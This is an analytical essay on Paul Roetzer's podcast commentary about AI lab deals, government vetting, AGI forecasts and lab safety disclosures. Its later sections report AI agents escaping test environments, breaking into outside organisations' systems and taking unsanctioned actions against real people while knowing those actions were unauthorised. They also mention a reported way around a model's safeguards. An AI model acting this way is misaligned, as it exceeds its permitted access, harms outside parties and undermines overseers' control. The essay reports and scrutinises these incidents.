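On 6 May 2026, during the second week of the Musk trial, Anthropic and SpaceX announced that Anthropic would use all the computing power at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. Colossus 1 has about 220,000 Nvidia chips and draws more than 300 megawatts. The same day, Musk said in a reply on X that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and become SpaceXAI.

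Earlier in the year Musk had called Anthropic's models "misanthropic" and evil. Now he wrote that he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and that "no one set off my evil detector". Anthropic used the new capacity to double the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code for paying customers.

Roetzer offered several explanations on The Artificial Intelligence Show three days later. He understood that Colossus 1 held a mix of chips, which made it awkward for training a large model but suitable for inference, the work of answering users' requests. Many of the chips were reportedly idle. Musk could train his own models at a newer site, Colossus 2, while Anthropic was "shopping for compute wherever they can get it".

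The money mattered too. Roetzer said SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and was losing $6 billion a year, and that this deal would bring in roughly as much. He did not say where the figures came from. The deal would also let SpaceX present itself to investors as a cloud computing company. Roetzer thought Musk would also enjoy helping OpenAI's main competitor, and that Musk had gained leverage over Anthropic, since he could take the computers away if he decided the company was evil after all.

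The extent of that leverage is doubtful. Anthropic also had agreements for up to five gigawatts with Amazon and another five with Google and the chip designer Broadcom. Colossus 1's capacity is about 3% of that total. But data centres take years to build and Colossus 1 was already running, so losing it would have hurt customers straight away, even if it mattered little in the long run.

Roetzer's first reaction, which proved premature, was that Musk seemed to be conceding the race to OpenAI and Anthropic and would now build AI mainly for SpaceX and Tesla. In June, days after its shares began trading, SpaceX agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion in stock, which put Musk in direct competition with Claude Code.

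His point about ownership is stronger. Google held 14% of Anthropic and 6% of SpaceX, he said, so in any such deal listeners should "just assume there's a footnote that Google also wins". Anthropic had also reportedly committed $200 billion to Google's cloud and chips. In 2024 he had described a race between companies trying hard to beat one another, but by 2026 a lab could lose customers to a competitor and still collect rent, or a share of the profits, from it. Such ties give the owners another reason to want the spending to continue.

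They can also leave a lab vulnerable to its backers. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, and in June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury secretary to report a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest public model. The model was offline days after its release.

### Vetting and export controls

Roetzer's 2024 argument left open the possibility that someone would intervene. The US government is the obvious candidate, but he doesn't trust it to do the job.

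In early May 2026 the White House was considering a federal review of new models before release. One official compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. The industry objected, and by the end of the week the plan had shrunk to voluntary cooperation on cybersecurity. Roetzer thought the security concerns were "well placed". He could imagine a review working if agreed-upon experts ran it as pure science, but in the current political climate he saw "zero chance of that happening".

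His evidence was a *New York Times* report that the FDA had blocked publication of studies supporting the safety of COVID and shingles vaccines. If officials would suppress a fairly objective finding about side effects, he argued, they would surely interfere with judgements about a model's political or religious bias. He also opposed leaving the country's future to five private companies "with no government oversight". He instead recommended a proposal from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, to put independent private bodies between the state and the labs.

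A month later the government stepped in anyway. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions, to trusted organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department used a 2018 export control law to require a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. According to The Artificial Intelligence Show, it was the first time Washington had effectively switched off a frontier model.

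Officials then told *Wired* that Anthropic would have to ensure nobody could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Roetzer explained that no lab could promise this about any language model, and he assumed someone in government knew it. He also suspected favouritism. At a summit of world leaders that month, Altman and Hassabis sat beside President Trump while Amodei was at another table, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the largest donor to Trump's political fund. Roetzer thought OpenAI might get quicker approval for an equally capable model. He contrasted the order to Anthropic with a February 2025 speech in which Vice President JD Vance had promised to avoid heavy regulation.

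The government lifted the controls after three weeks but kept the power to reimpose them. Roetzer had expected an agreement like this. He also guessed that the administration might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models within about thirty days, but it did not.

These events support much of his scepticism. The government blacklisted a company that had refused its terms, set a test nobody could pass, and by August was keeping its new review framework secret. But the seating at a summit proves little, and the June order had a real basis, even if the officials behind it were partisan. Epoch AI, a research group, found that an earlier version of Mythos was seven months ahead of past trends at developing ways to exploit software flaws. Roetzer himself cited and accepted this research.

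"Zero chance" also seems too strong a verdict on government testing in general, although Roetzer was talking about Washington. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body, reported that agents in its own trials had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and projects, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. By publishing its own accident, the institute showed that a government tester can at least be candid.

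Other opponents of vetting worry about delay. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, said that "a DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences, would leave models waiting in long queues while China pressed ahead. Fortune (2026) rejected this as a false choice and cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. This response addresses Sacks's objection better than Roetzer's, which is about who would do the inspecting.

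### When the labs ask to slow down

In 2024, the labs themselves were unlikely to slow the race. But in June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the leading companies find a coordinated way to pause, while OpenAI argued for a different approach (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July, and Altman said that month that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

Roetzer was partly exasperated by the July statement. "You're asking the government to save you from yourself," he said of OpenAI, which was still trying to build an automated AI researcher. He slightly overstated the request, since the signers had asked the government to help develop the tools to slow down, not to stop them.

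He took their fear seriously, though. Critics accused the labs of regulatory capture, of seeking rules that would shut out smaller competitors and open models. Roetzer said there was "too much evidence in the other direction" for that to be the whole story. He had been more skeptical of the labs' motives in 2024, when he assumed that OpenAI's safety committee was there to keep regulators away.

Later events gave him some support. When Coxon resigned in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with his warning. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. A company interested only in favourable rules would be unlikely to choose that message shortly before selling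 its shares. Still, the biggest labs could be sincerely afraid and also benefit commercially from rules written around them.

On 12 September Amodei went further and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Cheng (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that he proposed three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. The governments of those countries would then try to get authoritarian governments to join. The Artificial Intelligence Show covered the news three days later under the title "Labs Agree to Pace AI".

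The plan's outside evaluators could avoid the political interference Roetzer fears, and they resemble the independent bodies he recommended in May. His objection about competition is harder to answer. In June he said the United States could not let China take the lead, and Amodei wanted authoritarian governments involved only "to the extent this is possible". Amodei also warned that progress would still seem fast, so outsiders could not tell from a new release whether a lab was keeping its word. They would have to rely on the evaluators, who would first need each lab to give them access.

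## Lab leaders' claims about AGI and how far to trust them

The labs' calls to slow down rest on their leaders' forecasts that AGI is near and that AI will soon speed up its own development. Roetzer has repeated such forecasts to business audiences for years. In March 2024, on The Artificial Intelligence Show, he shared a previously unreported quotation from Altman. Adam Brotman, a former chief digital officer of Starbucks, and Andy Sack, a former adviser to Nadella, had interviewed Altman for a book in October 2023, a month before the board fired him. Altman told them that AGI was about five years away and that it would handle 95% of what marketers then used agencies, strategists and creative professionals for, almost instantly and at almost no cost.

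Many of Roetzer's listeners were marketers. A year later, he recalled that the quotation had gone viral "to some degree" and that people worried AGI would take everyone's jobs within a few years.

### Forecasts and their deadlines

The table lists the main forecasts that Roetzer has read out, discussed or linked to in his show notes.

| Who and when | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
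| Altman, October 2023 | AGI in "five years, give or take, maybe slightly longer" | Due around 2028 |
| Zuckerberg, early 2024 | Meta needs "to build for general intelligence" | A goal with no date |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human in 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, November 2024 | On recent trends, human-level AI by 2026 or 2027 | About a year left |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | AGI as soon as 2030 | Not due |
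| Clark, May 2026 | A 60% chance that AI does its own research and development by 2028 | Not due |
| Altman, August 2026 | An internal OpenAI system that he would call AGI by the end of the year | Due within weeks |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI superhuman at all purely digital work by the end of 2027 | Not due |

Musk clearly missed his first deadline. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, still estimated that the company was only 80% of the way to AGI. When Roetzer read out Musk's newer forecast on The Artificial Intelligence Show that month, he called Musk "a little aggressive with his timelines" and noted that full self-driving had been coming for ten years. Roetzer still cited the forecast as one reason to think that progress was speeding up. Given Musk's record, his forecast probably shouldn't count for much either way.

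Altman's 2023 forecast is harder to judge, because he gave Brotman and Sack two descriptions of AGI. The first was AI that makes new scientific breakthroughs on its own. By that test he looks too cautious, at least in mathematics. In September 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, according to The Artificial Intelligence Show, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

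The second description, about marketers, has until about 2028 to come true. So far, the slow adoption Roetzer sees inside large firms counts against it. As for "almost no cost", his show had run a segment in June on the soaring price of AI.

OpenAI has also set targets for automating its own research, which bear directly on Clark's estimate. In October 2025 Altman announced a goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal. The company both defined the goal and judged whether it had met it, and "intern" is a vague term, but few forecasts in this field have come true on time.

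The second target has become softer. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems alongside its staff. Roetzer read this out on The Artificial Intelligence Show in August and added that he had heard OpenAI people say it could happen by 2027. He didn't mention that the earlier goal was more ambitious.

### A moving target

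Roetzer discussed definitions of AGI most fully in episode 141 of The Artificial Intelligence Show, from the spring of 2025. He complained that the labs "keep changing the definition" and read out several versions. One OpenAI page describes AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. A Google DeepMind paper defines AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Hassabis had said "pretty much any cognitive task" in one interview and all the cognitive capabilities that humans have in another. A system with one serious weakness might therefore meet the DeepMind paper's definition but not Hassabis's.

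He then explained that the versions all describe a general system. Older AI learned one thing, such as chess, while a general system could move from chess to Pokémon or Uno and apply what it had learned, as people do. In the same episode, Roetzer predicted that AGI would emerge between 2027 and 2030.

Roetzer doesn't always keep the definitions apart himself. After reading out Altman's August 2026 forecast, he quoted the charter's test, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and concluded that OpenAI was promising to pass it that year. Altman actually said he would look at an internal system and say, "okay, fine, it's an AGI." He sounds more tired of arguing about the term than intent on applying the charter. If Altman had his 2023 test in mind, a system could qualify through mathematics alone and still be worse than people at most paid jobs.

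Roetzer also said he was "very, very confident" that at least one lab would claim AGI during 2026, though it might not be clear what the lab meant. This was a safe prediction, since Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the labs their chips, had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, according to Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026).

### Two rules that pull apart

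Roetzer sometimes treats the leaders who make these statements as informed witnesses. He has said, for example, that Altman posts things he already knows to be true. In June 2024, Roetzer urged business leaders to pay particular attention to the views of people inside the frontier labs.

Roetzer's other rule is to distrust certainty. In that same June episode of The Artificial Intelligence Show, he said that anyone who states with conviction what the world will look like in two years is exaggerating to make a point, overconfident, or misrepresenting reality for some reason, "potentially financial". He was referring to Musk, who had just said that probably none of us will have a job. But lab leaders are both the best-placed observers and some of the most confident forecasters, so the two rules often apply to the same statement.

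In October 2023, Altman posted that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. In June 2026, Roetzer's show covered an AI that had out-persuaded world champions, so Altman seems to have had the order right. But that result came more than two and a half years after his post, so he was more likely making a good guess than describing something he had already seen.

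In episode 141, Roetzer said he was "pretty convinced" that most labs don't know what their own models will do 18 to 24 months ahead, although he thought they had a good idea of the next twelve. This offers a way to reconcile the rules, which is to trust insiders a fair amount about the next model and much less about 2030. OpenAI's research intern, announced eleven months ahead, fits this approach, but Musk's failed forecast for 2025 shows that short-range forecasts can also be wrong.

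#### The Balwit essay

Avital Balwit was chief of staff to Amodei when she published "My Last Five Years of Work" in *Palladium* magazine in 2024. She was 25 and wrote that the next three years might be her last of work. She expected AI to excel first at any job that people do online.

Roetzer first checked that she was real. Her LinkedIn profile did not mention the job, so he looked into her career and found that she was a Rhodes scholar who had risen through communications at Anthropic. He also wondered whether Claude had helped her write the piece. He then called it one of the best articles on AI he had read, and made it a main topic of the show after his post about it drew a large response over the weekend.

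Balwit reported that each new version of Anthropic's model was more capable than the last. She was in a position to know, and later models have supported her claim. In August 2026 Kaput said that AI agents using a web browser, which had "sucked" a year earlier, could now do tasks that companies pay people $100,000 a year to do. Roetzer singled out Balwit's useful suggestion to judge the model against the person who would otherwise do the task, not against the best person in the world.

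Whether employment ends depends on prices, laws, customers and managers, and working at Anthropic gives no one special insight into those. Balwit's employer also sells the AI that would replace workers. When Anthropic filed to go public in late 2026, it described a future of "virtual collaborators" and $40 trillion in knowledge work, according to The Artificial Intelligence Show's *Anthropic Files for IPO, The Self-Driving Company* (2026).

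Roetzer warned about financial motives minutes after reading her essay aloud, but he aimed the warning at Musk and didn't mention her own financial interest. Her hedging partly excuses him, since she wrote "might" while Musk had been almost certain. The three years she wrote about end in mid-2027. In September 2026, the show discussed data suggesting an AI jobs boom, under the heading "AI Jobs Apocalypse Postponed?"

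### Is it marketing?

Fortune reported that some academics regard talk of AGI as marketing that helps the labs raise capital. OpenAI's fundraising gives this view some support. By early April 2025 the company had closed a $40 billion round, then the largest private technology deal on record, and had titled its announcement "New funding to build towards AGI".

On The Artificial Intelligence Show that April, Kaput asked whether the money was really for AGI or for ordinary competition for consumers. "A little mix of both," Roetzer replied. He then read out figures showing that OpenAI expected to burn nearly $7 billion in 2025 and about $20 billion in 2027, and to turn a profit only around the end of the decade. Those figures lend some support to the critics, because investors in such a company have to believe in something bigger than chatbot subscriptions.

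An issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, *Seedance Makes a Splash, Nvidia’s AI-Guided Designs, Robots Learn to Forge*, argues that pricing also gives the labs "a strong incentive" to present their products as replacements for employees. It points out that business software often costs between $100 and $1,000 per user per year, but if buyers compare an AI product with a $100,000 salary instead, $10,000 starts to look reasonable.

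Roetzer had described much the same mechanism in April 2025. OpenAI was considering charging $20,000 a month to license what he called a human replacement agent. He guessed that this price might look cheap in two years, when the company might be charging a million. He did not consider that the comparison with salaries might be part of the sales pitch.

Roetzer answers the sceptics by saying that the insiders mean what they say. To the people closest to the technology, he said, AGI's arrival in two, five or seven years "truly seems like inevitability". He is probably right that they are sincere, but a sincere belief can raise money just as effectively as a cynical one, and it can also be wrong. Results since then are a better reply, because a company that had only a story to sell would not have solved a Millennium Prize problem. The sceptics' objection still mostly holds for claims about dates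 and job losses, which investors cannot check before they invest.

### Admissions against interest

A lab has less reason to invent bad news about itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic had reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three such incidents, the earliest from April.

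Roetzer recommended Anthropic's account to listeners on 3 August and read a long passage aloud. He accepted its two reassuring points: a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left the models connected to the internet, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The second gave him some peace of mind. He laughed at the company's verdict that Claude's conduct fell "short of ideal behavior", which he called corporate speak, and stressed that Anthropic had no idea any of this was happening.

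The admission is easy to believe because it hurt Anthropic. He might have been warier of the reassuring explanation that came with it, since that helped the company and only Anthropic had examined the evidence.

By 31 August he had a better source for the OpenAI incident. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They found that the agents often recognised that their actions were unauthorised but rarely stopped because of it. Roetzer told listeners several times that OpenAI had let the investigators examine only about a week of activity, and none of the later intrusion into the company's own systems. He was right to stress this, because even an outside investigation depends on what the lab agrees to show.

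Greenblatt has also forecast four or five years' worth of AI progress in a single year as the typical outcome. Roetzer passed the forecast on with evident respect. Greenblatt had seen records that the public had not, and he doesn't work for a company that sells models.

The disclosures could themselves be a kind of advertising, and Roetzer's use of them shows how that might work. He told managers to imagine the same persistence "applied, safely to real work", and used the incidents to explain how far agents had moved beyond chatbots. But the disclosures also had a downside for the labs. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI. In a poll answered by only a few dozen of the show's listeners, 55% said that the OpenAI incident had lowered their trust in AI companies, and 10% said that the company's openness had raised it.

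On 17 September OpenAI announced six further cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). Roetzer had already concluded in August, on The Artificial Intelligence Show, that the labs were "having a hard time controlling" their models. By the end of August, despite selling AI courses, he said he would support a pause in training runs, though he didn't expect one.

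#### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, went further than the companies when he left Anthropic in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that he accused the labs of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The show led its 15 September episode with his resignation and spent almost 39 of the 94 minutes on it, under the heading "Anthropic Researcher Sounds Red Alert on AI Safety".

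According to *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), he addressed the marketing objection directly in his post, writing that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over and that "this is not a marketing stunt." Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed his central warning.

Coxon is an excellent witness to what his colleagues believe, by Roetzer's first rule, and he gave up his job to say it. That makes it hard to dismiss the fear inside the labs as sales talk. His account doesn't make the end of the decade a reliable date, though, because he was looking more than three years ahead and Roetzer thinks insiders have a good idea of their own models only twelve months out.

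### What he tells managers to do

Roetzer says his most common refrain is that "no one really knows what happens next". He advises managers to follow a vetted list of sources, as he does, and to make sure the people on it disagree with one another.

Roetzer's usual example of expert disagreement is Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google over concerns about AI safety. In 2024 LeCun argued that large language models were a distraction on the way to human-level intelligence because they could not understand the physical world, remember persistently, reason or plan. Hinton thought that they already seemed to understand what they were doing and would keep getting smarter. Roetzer didn't choose between them, but he said people should hear LeCun out even when nearly everyone else disagreed, because LeCun had often been proved right after years in the minority. In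 April 2026 Roetzer was still telling listeners of The Artificial Intelligence Show that the brightest minds in AI disagreed on basics, including what AGI means.

This is sound but incomplete, because a manager also needs a way to judge whose claims are proving right. One way is to write down what each expert says AI cannot do and check again a year later. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that these systems cannot reason, but much weaker evidence about whether AI understands the physical world.

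Roetzer tells managers to decide what they think is likely, keep "A, B and C options" ready in case they are wrong, and assess how each outcome would affect their teams. One option he described in 2024 was to keep the staff and grow without hiring. He believed his company, then seven people, already produced more than the agency of about 19 he used to run.

By August 2026, his own view was that companies would change much more slowly than the technology. After a month or two of meetings with the people in charge of AI at large firms, he expected the change to look "way more like a slope than a cliff", because organisations resist new ways of working. A plan based on that view doesn't depend on whether Altman calls something AGI in December. Kaput suggested that managers test the technology themselves by turning on browser use in ChatGPT, giving it some real research to do, and watching how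 well it performs.
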